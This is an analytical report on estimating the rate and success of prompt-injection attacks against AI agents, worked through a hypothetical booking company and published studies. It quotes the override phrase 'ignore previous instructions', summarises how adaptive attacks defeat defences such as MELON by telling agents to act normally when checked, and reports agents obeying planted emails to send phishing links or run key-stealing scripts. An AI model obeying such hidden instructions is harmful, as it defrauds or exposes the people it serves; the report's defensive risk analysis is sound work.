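This protection may be weaker for AI agents. Florêncio and Herley note that users can all be sloppy as long as they are sloppy in different ways, but thousands of companies run agents on the same few models. A wording that works against the model at one company could work at many others. The agents' tools still differ between companies, so the attacks that spread most easily are probably those that need only common tools, such as email or a command line. A false refund at the booking company also requires a valid booking number, which an attacker can't reuse on the next victim.

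Attackers may also ignore a workable attack because an easier one gets them as much. Researchers had shown that a thief could use a stolen European bank card without its PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves didn't need this attack, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection. Similarly, a customer has little reason to hide instructions in an email to a support agent that refunds anyone who says the hotel was dirty.

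### Finding targets and collecting the money

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the attacker's cost. Spam is scalable, but an email researched and written for one accountant isn't.

Attackers who spend effort on each target have to choose well, which is hard when good targets are rare. Suppose one target in 10,000 is good and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. Herley shows that the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest.

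A thief looking for companies whose support agent can issue refunds might treat a reply within seconds as a sign that a company is suitable. Suppose 90% of suitable companies reply that fast and 5% of the others do. Fast replies are then 18 times as common among suitable companies. But if one company in 10,000 is suitable, only about one in 560 of those that reply quickly will be, so the thief would waste nearly all the effort on unsuitable ones.

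Getting access is also easier than getting money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. The booking company can likewise send refunds only to the card that paid for the booking, so that a stranger who fools the support agent gains nothing. This rule should reduce attempts by strangers even though the model is just as easy to fool.

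Customers, by contrast, already have a booking, a card on file and the company's address. In the earlier example, 1,000 emails with hidden refund instructions cost the company $1,080 that it never got back, so the senders gained $1.08 per email on average. For that amount, it would hardly be worth a stranger's time to find a valid booking number, but a customer needs only a few minutes to write the email.

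If a new control halved the success probability, the average gain would fall to 54 cents, and some customers might stop trying. The effect rate would then fall by more than half. Conversely, a control that fails can attract more attempts, so the company should be careful about changing one factor in its estimate without changing the other. Customers don't know the average gain, though, and one who has read a stranger's boast about a free holiday may expect the full $180.

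How much of this applies depends on the threat source. Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to strangers who want money, and explicitly exclude attackers who are motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, or who want one particular victim. Their argument also concerns consumers, not businesses. It fits someone who writes a malicious package well, and someone posing as a supplier reasonably well, but it hardly applies to a resentful employee or a state-backed group. Agent error involves no decision to attack, so its frequency depends on how much work the agents do and how hard that work is.

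### Whether AI makes more attacks pay

Florêncio and Herley wrote when a person had to do most of the work in a targeted attack. A language model can now read a company's website, identify its suppliers and write a convincing email. If that makes targeted attacks nearly as cheap as spam, many that used to lose money could become profitable.

Suppose a thief who poses as a supplier spends $40 worth of time on each company, and one company in 200 pays a false invoice of $3,000. The average gain is $15, so the thief loses $25 per company and gives up. If the cost falls to $20, the attack still loses money, but at $10 it makes $5 per company, and the thief has a reason to try every company he can find. Attempts can therefore stay close to zero for years and then rise quickly, so past counts are a poor guide to how often attackers will try an attack that is only just unprofitable.

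The evidence that AI has already lowered attackers' costs is mixed. Claw Times summarises an OWASP round-up of eight incidents between 1 January and 11 April 2026. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and exploit development against Mexican government agencies. This shows that attackers find the tools useful, but not how much money they saved, and the targets weren't AI agents.

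Exploit prices are another clue. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, noted that a recent model, Mythos, produced working exploits about three times out of four, and expected the market price of exploits to fall. But Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, still offers up to $7 million for a set of flaws that together let an attacker take over an iPhone. This is weak evidence against a general collapse in costs, because iPhones are among the best-defended products in the world. Exploits for neglected software could have become much cheaper without affecting that price.

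VulnCheck's counts for the first half of 2026 follow a similar pattern, with published software flaws rising much faster than newly exploited ones. AI may have done more to make flaws easier to find than to make them profitable to exploit, though other explanations are possible.

In an April 2026 post on its security blog, Google says it expects attacks on agents to grow in scale and sophistication. It argues that attackers are automating their work, which lowers their costs, and that more capable agents are more valuable targets. Google gives no measurements of cost or value, so this is a forecast. For instructions hidden on web pages, the argument about value seems stronger. Adding a line of hidden text to a page cost almost nothing even before AI, so lower costs can't make much difference. If few people have done it for profit, that is probably because it earned little, which could change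 as agents gain the ability to pay, buy and send.

The booking company should apply the objection to each threat source separately. False invoices require research and a believable manner, both of which AI makes easier, so the company should raise its estimate of how often they are attempted and widen the range. It has less reason to make these changes for customers who make up complaints, because lying about a dirty hotel room already took little effort.

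### Hidden instructions on the public web

Two research teams have looked for injections on public web pages, the route by which an attacker could reach the booking company's research agent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger published count. It covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), taken from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

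The researchers searched web pages from Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and then checked the matches, partly by hand. More than half of these matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers also added pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. In total, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

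Most of the injections are copies of one another. The team sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of cases. The most common one tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. The researchers also inferred what each injection was for:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce junk | 8,894 | 7,311 |
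| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

(An injection can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

Site operators appear to have written about 80% of the injections themselves. Many want to keep AI systems away or make copying unpleasant, so they are more like the website owner in the earlier hard case than like thieves. However, the first row includes 157 injections that try to make an agent run a harmful command, such as deleting a database table.

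To calculate exposure from this, the company needs the number of affected pages and the number of pages searched. It has to leave out the Censys and Shodan pages, because the team found them by searching for the phrases and there is no total to divide by. Common Crawl alone had 9,676 affected pages in 1.2 billion, or about 8 per million.

If the research agent read 100,000 random Common Crawl pages a year, it would encounter an injection about 0.8 times a year. Across all the sources, at most 151 pages had an injection that tried to run a command or steal data. Even if all of them came from Common Crawl, the agent would encounter one about once every 80 years.

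The research agent doesn't read pages at random. The affected pages in Common Crawl sit on only 285 hosts, so most companies' agents will never see one, but an agent that visits one of those hosts every day will see hundreds. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on air travel sites than on shopping sites and job listings, so a travel company's agent may meet fewer injections than the average suggests. But it also compares hotels, and a hotel owner has an obvious reason to plant a line telling AI systems to recommend the place. Doing so costs nothing and could bring in guests, so the company should expect attempts at promotion before attempts at theft.

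The count also covers only one point in time. When the team looked up older copies of the affected pages, 66% of those they could retrieve from a year earlier already had an injection. An agent that reads the same page every week reads the same injection 52 times a year, and each reading is an attempt. The company can only get a yearly rate by multiplying the density of injections by the number of pages its own agent reads in a year, counting repeat visits.

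Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models obey what they had found. They gave 100 of the injections to 13 models, with each page in four formats, and asked for a summary. Here is how often the models followed the injected instruction instead:

| Format of the page | All models |
|---|---|
| Plain text, with all the formatting removed | 3.9% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it | 1.1% |
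| Raw response from the server | 0.2% |

Small models did worst, obeying 8% of the injections in plain text. The formatting probably helps models resist because it reveals that the text was hidden, a clue missing from plain text. Some of the low rates overstate the models' resistance, however. More than a quarter of the runs with raw responses failed, largely because the page was too long for the model.

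The models had no tools in this test, so a model that obeyed an injection wrote a strange summary but had no operational effect. If the research agent obeyed 3.9% of the 0.8 injections it met each year, it would write one such summary about every 32 years. On these figures, the public web looks like a minor source of attempts for a company of this size.

### Google's scan and the limits of keyword searches

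Google's post also describes a search of Common Crawl. Its team looked for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was a real injection, and reviewed the results by hand. The team found pranks, such as an instruction to change the agent's tone, as well as advice on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to deter AI visitors. One page in the last group was designed to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading.

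A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google judged them crude and unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive, and the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued for a year, the rate of malicious pages would roughly triple, and the estimate for the booking company would go from once in 80 years to about once in 26. But Google doesn't publish the counts behind the percentage, so the growth could be from only 25 cases to 33.

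The two studies agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Both used Common Crawl and both began with lists of known phrases, so they share the same gaps:

- Common Crawl skips most social media and anything behind a login.
- An injection in another language, or one that disguises its wording, can escape the search. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this reason.
- An injection in the social-engineering style that OpenAI describes may contain none of the phrases. A list of blunt commands will mostly find blunt commands, so the low sophistication that Google reports is partly a result of how it searched.
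- An attacker who wants one company's data has no reason to put the injection on a page that everyone can read.

The biggest gap is email, because three of the booking company's agents read text that outsiders send or submit to the company, and crawls of public pages don't cover inboxes. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes attackers placing instructions in the data that an office assistant uses, sometimes without the user typing anything. He treats this as a continuing problem for defenders, but the company can't use a description of the method to estimate how often to expect it.

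An attacker who writes a web page has to wait for an agent to visit it, but one who emails a support address can be fairly sure the company will process the message. The company therefore shouldn't use the web rate of 8 per million as an estimate for its inbox.

Field evidence is better for attacks on the software around agents than for attacks through the text they read. VulnCheck's decoys, for example, recorded attackers breaking in through Langflow using ordinary software flaws, which they already know how to find and profit from. The coding agent's exposure to malicious packages has more in common with these attacks than with hidden text on a web page. The company would estimate this exposure by multiplying the number of package versions the agent installs in a year by the share of such packages that are malicious. It knows the first number but would have to ask a package registry or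 a security firm for the second.

### The OWASP vote and the incident records

Practitioners' ranking of these threats is quite different from a ranking based on incident records. OWASP publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models, and released the 2026 edition in August. Earlier editions relied on expert consensus. For this one, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

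According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail to classify. OWASP weighted a practitioner vote at 75% and the incident data at 25%.

Prompt injection ranked first again, though on the incident data alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Voters put misinformation, which means false output that people rely on, near the bottom, but the incident data put it near the top. It ended up two places higher than in the previous edition.

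Because of the weights, the final order mostly reflects what practitioners worry about, and a risk with few incidents can still come first. If both the vote and the data used a scale from 0 to 10, which simplifies OWASP's own formula, a risk with 10 in the vote and 0 in the data would score 7.5. A risk with 1 in the vote and 9 in the data would score 3. Even a risk with 10 in the data would need more than about 6.7 in the vote to overtake the first one.

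Practitioners' votes may be useful because practitioners see attacks that never reach a public database. But they also read the same headlines as everyone else, so Casey's complaint about the "TV news effect" could apply to them. A vote on which risks are "most critical" also mixes likelihood with severity, and we don't know how much weight each voter gave to either.

The incident data also has biases. Databases of software flaws count flaws, not attempts, so an attack tried 10,000 times may have one entry or none. EchoLeak could appear in such a database as one incident even though it has no known victims. Databases of harm depend on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it, which is easier when a chatbot gives a customer false information than when an agent quietly leaks a file.

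The counts also depend on how incidents are classified. Prompt injection is a method and misinformation is an outcome, so one event can be both. If a hidden instruction makes an agent reveal customer records, someone might file the event under sensitive information disclosure, which is second on OWASP's list. That would lower the count for prompt injection without any change in what attackers do. About 14% of the incidents had too little detail to classify. Injections may be overrepresented among them, because finding one usually means reading the whole conversation.

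Misinformation ranks high in the data, which is a reason for the booking company to take plain agent error seriously. Even without an attack, the support agent can promise a refund that the company's rules don't allow. ReversingLabs reports that excessive agency, where an agent has more power or freedom than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third.

### Three explanations for the low count

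According to CyberSaint, OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that years of work on protection have stopped attacks from succeeding while the opportunities for attack haven't shrunk. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have little interest or because attacks succeed without anyone noticing.

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

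recorded incidents = attempts × success probability × share of effects that somebody records

Each explanation makes a different quantity small. With invented numbers, all of them can produce the same count:

| Explanation | Attempts | Success probability | Actual effects | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defences | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Little interest | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
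| Poor detection | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

An incident database holds only the last column, so we can't use it to distinguish between the explanations. If defences are keeping the count low, relaxing them would be a mistake. If attackers aren't interested, a company could spend its defence budget on something else for now, as long as it watches for signs that their interest is growing. If nobody is noticing the attacks, the company needs to improve its records before its defences.

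Low interest among attackers seems the best explanation for how few malicious injections appear on public web pages. Both scans found few, and almost none of high quality. Defences on the reader's side can't have removed text from other people's websites, but they could have discouraged attackers who expected to fail from writing it, which makes the explanations harder to separate than the table suggests. Still, planting an injection takes so little effort that even a small chance of profit should have attracted more people.

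Tests by Khodayari and colleagues provide some evidence that good defences help. Closed-source models, which companies such as OpenAI run, obeyed 0.6% of the injections, while small open models obeyed 4.2%, though the models also differ in size and many other ways. Because there are so few malicious pages, seven times as many successful attacks would still be a small number.

Poor detection is the hardest explanation to rule out, particularly for email. A false refund looks routine in the payment records. Attacks on ordinary software leave clearer traces, yet the US government's catalogue still omitted most of the flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoys.

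Better data could show whether the low count of effects is due to strong defences or to little interest from attackers. Companies that run large agent services could publish how many injections reach their agents, including those that fail, along with the number of messages processed. A high number of injections would suggest that attackers are interested. Researchers could also set up decoy agents that read email and appear to control money, give half strong defences and half weak ones, and expose both groups in the same way for several months. If defences explain the low count, there should be far more effects in the weakly defended group, whereas if attackers aren't interested, there should be few in either group.

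A company can estimate what share of successful attacks it detects by attacking its own agent. The booking company's engineers could place 50 harmless test injections in the support inbox over a month, each asking the agent to take some distinctive action, and let them through the filters. If the agent obeys ten and the staff notice two of those, the company is detecting about 20% of successful attacks, and it should multiply the number it sees by roughly five to estimate the total. With only ten cases, the true share could easily be as low as 3% or as high as 55%, so the company would be wise to run more tests before relying on the multiplier.

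### Counting attempts in the company's own inbox

The company can estimate the number of attempts itself. Each year, it can pick 1,000 of the support agent's 60,000 emails at random and have somebody read them, including any text that the email program would hide. If the reader finds ten with hidden refund instructions, the estimate is 1%, or 600 attempts a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 300 to 1,100. If the reader finds none, the company can be fairly sure that the share is below 0.3%, or 180 attempts a year.

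The sample has to be random. If the reader looks only at emails that a filter has flagged, the count will leave out any attacks the filter missed, just as the web scans leave out injections whose wording isn't on their lists of phrases. The reader should also record any invented grievances they can recognise, since these need no hidden text and may well outnumber the injections.

A sample of this size will probably miss rare attackers. If a state-backed group writes to the company twice a year, the chance that either email is among the 1,000 is about 3%. The billing agent handles far fewer documents, so the accounts team could look for false invoices by checking all of them against the suppliers' known bank details. Attacks by package authors leave no trace in the inbox, and to find attacks by employees the company would have to look at changes to prompts and settings. Even so, a few days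 of reading each year would let the company replace the most uncertain number in its estimate with a count.

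## How often an attempt succeeds

The booking company can measure its attempt rate by counting hostile emails. To calculate an effect rate, it also needs the probability that an attempt succeeds. Researchers have published many test results that might supply this probability, but they range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model.

### What a success rate depends on

SuperAlign, a website about AI risk, lists some of Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, to inject instructions into two kinds of agent.

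| Agent | Extra safeguards | Tries allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates a computer through its screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Writes code with a restricted set of tools | On or off | 200 | 0% |

A success rate for 200 tries counts the attack as successful if any one of them works, so it will normally be higher than the rate for a single try. The safeguards lowered the rate by about a quarter, and the type of agent made more difference than either the safeguards or the number of tries.

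The table leaves out two other conditions, the attacker's skill and the stage at which the tester counts a success. A tester who pastes in well-known attacks will usually succeed less often than one who studies the target and writes new ones. The stage also changes the rate. With the hidden refund instructions, the agent followed the instructions in 10% of the emails it read, but only 1.5% led to a payment.

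Before using a published rate, the company therefore needs to know who attacked, how many tries they had, which controls were on and what counted as success. This is difficult to learn from many papers. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found that researchers measure success in different ways and seldom test defences against attackers who adapt to them.

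### Attacks adapted to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but they had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks.

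Their main method against agents was an automated search. A language model writes a candidate injection, the software tries it on the defended agent, and a second model scores how close it came. The first model then rewrites the most promising candidates, for up to 800 tries. The tests used 80 simulated office and travel tasks. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
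|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks the text to trust) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| PIGuard (a separate detector) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (runs the task twice) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

(The medians leave out the cases where the search never succeeded.)

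MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, something in the text it read must be causing them, and MELON raises an alarm. The search adapted by finding injections that tell the agent to behave normally when the task is to write a summary. Against one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

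Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most submissions failed, and with MELON switched on, no more than 2.4% succeeded against any model. These results suggest that people can break this defence, although an attempt against it rarely works. The 2.4% figure isn't a good estimate of an ordinary attacker's success rate, because the participants ranged from experts to beginners and many kept submitting shorter versions of a text that had already worked.

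These attackers had more information and computing power than a stranger would have. The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search received the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard that is. A stranger who emails the booking company's support agent sees only its replies and whether a refund arrives.

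The paper still recommends detectors as a limited defence that stops some unsophisticated attackers. But they can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. With PIGuard switched on, the share of these tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%.

### Getting the text in front of the agent

In these tests, the hostile text was always in something the agent read. An agent that searches a large archive reads only a few of its documents, and an injection in any of the others has no effect.

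Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this step separately in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026). Many agents search with an embedding model, which turns each document and question into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The agent then reads, say, the five documents whose lists are closest to the question's. Chang and colleagues planted one hostile document for each of 100 questions in each of 11 standard document collections. With an ordinary injection, the search never returned the hostile document.

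They then added a short string of words solely to move the document closer to the question. To find this string, their program draws 5,000 random strings, keeps the best-scoring 20%, draws new strings resembling those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It needs no access to the archive or to the inside of the embedding model, and costs as little as $0.21 per question. In seven of the collections, strings of five to ten tokens got the hostile document into the top five almost every time. In the hardest collections, it took about 15 tokens to succeed more than 80% of the time.

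Chang and colleagues measured whether the attack had its intended effect, using an archive of emails from the energy company Enron. They asked an agent ten routine questions about the archive, planting one hostile email for each, and repeated the experiment five times. An agent running on GPT-4o followed the email's instruction to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98% of runs. When the instruction was to run a script that steals login keys, it complied in 2%. The same script ran in 80% of runs when several agents shared the work, possibly because the agent that ran it received it from another agent, without the email.

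GPT-4o is now an old model, so the differences between its success rates are probably more useful than the rates themselves. Attacks that used the same route into the same model succeeded 2% or 98% of the time, depending on what the attacker wanted. A company that knows only how often its agent obeys injections overall may therefore badly misjudge how often an injection would get it to issue a refund.

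Getting a hostile email retrieved is also easier than the first result suggests if the attacker can guess what the user will ask. In the phishing-link and script tests, copying the user's question into the email was enough to get it retrieved every time. But an optimised string often fails on a different embedding model. One built for a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. Chang and colleagues also didn't test searches that combine embeddings with keywords or re-rank the results.

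The booking company's support agent reads every email that gets past the spam filter, so retrieval doesn't protect it. Retrieval would protect an agent that searches last year's correspondence, because an attacker's email reaches that agent only if a search returns it. An attempt counts only once it reaches the agent, so the company should record failed retrieval as a lower attempt rate. Lowering the success probability as well would count the same protection twice.

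### What happens after the agent reads it

An injection can also become less effective as an agent works. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) measured this in an NVIDIA research assistant in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. The assistant summarises its sources, refines the summary through further searches, and then writes a final report. They wrote 22 attack scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored each run after each of the three steps.

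The attack came from outside content in 14 of the scenarios and from the user in the other eight. For the outside-content attacks, Ghosh and colleagues put the hostile text straight into the search results, skipping retrieval so that they could study the later steps.

| Source of the attack | Average score after the first summary | Average score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | 0.38 | 0.17 |
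| The user | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Each rewriting removed some of what the attacker had planted in outside content. (The paper describes the two later steps as reducing the risk by 68% and 65%, but the scores fit only if 68% and 65% are the shares of the risk that remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.) A user's own harmful request survived intact, probably because every later step is designed to fulfil the user's request.

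The scores aren't success rates, because a partly successful attack could earn half a point. A score of 0.17 could mean that 17% of attacks fully succeeded or that 34% half succeeded. An AI judge awarded many of the scores, and in a sample of 99 it agreed exactly with people 77% of the time. The averages also don't show that at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. Adding instructions to the last step not to include unrelated links or phrases roughly halved the scores for the attacks it was meant to stop, but at least one attack still fully succeeded in each of those scenarios.

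The booking company's research agent works similarly, so a test that stopped at its first summary might make the risk look more than twice as high as it is. The billing agent lacks this protection if it reads an invoice and pays it in the next step.

### Figures for models from 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of how well several models resist indirect injection, which Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes:

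| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 try | Within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Not quoted | 20.8% |

According to TechFeed, the test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had scored nearly perfectly. Anthropic has an interest in a table that ranks its own models first, though the outside partners make a rigged test less likely.

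A tenfold gap between models is large enough that the choice of model counts as a security control. The success rates themselves are less certain than the gap. If the 1,130 attacks are a fixed set, as the description suggests, someone who wrote attacks specifically for Opus 5 and the controls around it would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

Jailbreaking is a different kind of attack, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its rules. VentureBeat reports that when the testing firm Promptfoo tried to jailbreak GPT-5.2, it succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. A dishonest customer arguing with the support agent is in a similar position, so a success rate measured on single emails could be far too low for a customer who keeps replying.

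### One try and a hundred

Anthropic has also reported a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker, which, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* puts it, is a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. If every try has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 works is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Real tries aren't independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates at three numbers of tries, which we can compare with the formula:

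| Tries | Reported | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The most likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the rest. The average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries at each target, the attacker has beaten only 43% of them. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's success, because an attacker who learns from each failure gets better.

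The company has to use a success rate that matches what it counts as an attempt. Suppose six customers each send 100 hostile emails a year, and each email independently has a 1% chance of getting a refund. If the company counts emails, it can expect 600 × 1%, or six, false refunds a year. If it counts customers, each has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund, so it can expect about four of the six to succeed, some more than once. Multiplying 600 emails by 63% would wrongly give 378 false refunds, because 63% is the rate per customer.

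The company can also limit the number of tries. If it transfers a customer to a human employee after five refused refund requests, each customer's chance of success falls from 63% to about 5%, even though the model is no better at resisting each request.

### When no attack succeeds

A series of tests with no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 independent tests all fail is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is just under 1%, so after 300 failures the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At 600 hostile emails a year, that could still mean up to about six false refunds. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a close estimate of this 95% limit, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a success.

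The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. By the same calculation, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such scenarios.

This limit assumes that the tests are independent. Running 30 attacks ten times each also gives 300 tests, but if each attack either always works or always fails, the company has only 30 independent results, and the limit is closer to 10%.

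The upper limit on the success rate applies only to the kind of attacker tested. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini had a 0% success rate, which would give a limit of about 4% with 80 cases, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75%. Further failed tests of the fixed attack would have lowered the limit, making it more misleading about the risk from adaptive attackers.

### Should a planner assume that attacks succeed?

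Some people draw a simple lesson from results like these, which is to stop estimating success probabilities and assume that attacks work. Their argument has three premises:

1. Skilled attackers break every defence they seriously try to break.
2. The organisation will face attackers like that.
3. An attacker who breaks the defence causes an operational effect.

The conclusion is that the planner should set the success probability to 100%.

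The evidence for the first premise is good where the defence relies on a model recognising hostile text, but weaker where ordinary code limits what the agent can do. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that fix their list of tool calls before reading any outside text, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. Hostile text couldn't make a billing agent built this way email customer records, but the agent could still pay an inflated invoice.

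The second premise is true of some threat sources and false of others. A state-backed group can build a copy of the support agent and practise on it for weeks. An employee may know the prompts and the refund limits, and may not need to deceive the model. Most dishonest customers, however, make a few attempts and never find out why they failed, and the author of a hostile web page may not even know that an agent has read it. Somebody who has researched the company to pose as a supplier falls between these two groups. Agent error involves no attack, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

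However, an unskilled customer can paste in a prompt that an expert has posted online and will then succeed about as often as the expert did, at least until the company changes its controls. This is the best reason to worry about skilled attackers even if they never target the company themselves. The company should raise its estimate of how often customers' attempts succeed when a working prompt starts to circulate, but it needn't assume that every customer already has one.

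The third premise confuses an agent obeying hostile text with its action taking effect, which are separate stages on the way to a loss. An agent that obeys may request a refund for a booking that doesn't exist, or the payment system may reject its request.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true, because "broken" in these studies means only that an attack worked at least once, often after dozens of tries. The company can reasonably assume that a state-backed group will succeed if an attempt means a whole campaign, but not if it means a single email.

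A planner who assumes that every attempt succeeds cannot rank sources properly. In an earlier example, customers made 600 attempts a year with a 1.5% chance of success, while a state-backed group tried once in 20 years and succeeded half the time. The customers' effect rate was 360 times the group's. If every attempt succeeds, it becomes 12,000 times the group's. People make this assumption to take skilled attackers seriously, but it pushes those attackers further down the list because it removes the advantage of their skill. It can also reverse the order of two sources. A source that tries 60 times a year and succeeds 1% of the time causes fewer effects than one that tries twice a year and succeeds 90% of the time, but it would rank far above the second source if every attempt were assumed to succeed.

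A planner who assumes that every attempt succeeds also can't compare controls that work by making attacks fail, because a filter that stops half of all injections would appear to achieve nothing.

The company can keep most of this caution by assuming only that the agent always obeys, and using its existing estimates for the later stages. Of the hidden refund instructions that the agent obeyed, 15% led to a refund. If the agent had obeyed all 600, the company would have paid 90 false refunds instead of nine, so it is relying on the model to prevent about 81 a year. A skilled attacker would probably get more requests past the payment system, so 90 isn't an upper limit. If the company isn't comfortable relying on the model this much, it can tighten the payment system's checks, which don't depend on how persuasive an email is.

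## Structural possibility: a tool that every agent can call

All five of the booking company's agents can call the refund tool, but only one has a use for it. A security auditor would probably report this as a serious problem. It isn't obvious how it should affect the company's ranking of adversaries, though, because the agents have the same permission whichever adversary attacks.

### Possibility, exposure, vulnerability and likelihood

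An attack path is structurally possible if permissions allow it, whether or not anyone uses it. Structural possibility is easy to confuse with exposure, vulnerability and likelihood. The support and reporting agents show how the four differ.

| Term | Question | Support agent | Reporting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural possibility | Do its permissions let it issue a refund? | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure | Can an adversary get text in front of it? | Yes, by email | Not directly |
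| Vulnerability | Is there a weakness that would let an attempt succeed? | Yes, the model sometimes obeys hostile text | Yes, if it runs on the same model |
| Likelihood | How many false refunds a year should the company expect? | Some | Almost none |

Dehghantanha lists "tool present" among the typical preconditions of attacks through tools. An attack can't work until its preconditions are met, but they can be met for years without an attack.

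Researchers have measured exposure and vulnerability separately. Many agents use tools offered by programs called MCP servers, which follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports scans from July 2026 that found about 640 active MCP servers on the public internet. Of the 464 servers in one scan, 193 were missing from the next, three days later. Exposure can evidently change within days, while a permission usually lasts until somebody removes it.

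*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) traced how data moves through the code of 15,452 MCP server projects and found 549 groups of routes by which outside input might reach a dangerous operation. The researchers confirmed 118 vulnerabilities, but this count doesn't show whether anyone has exploited them.

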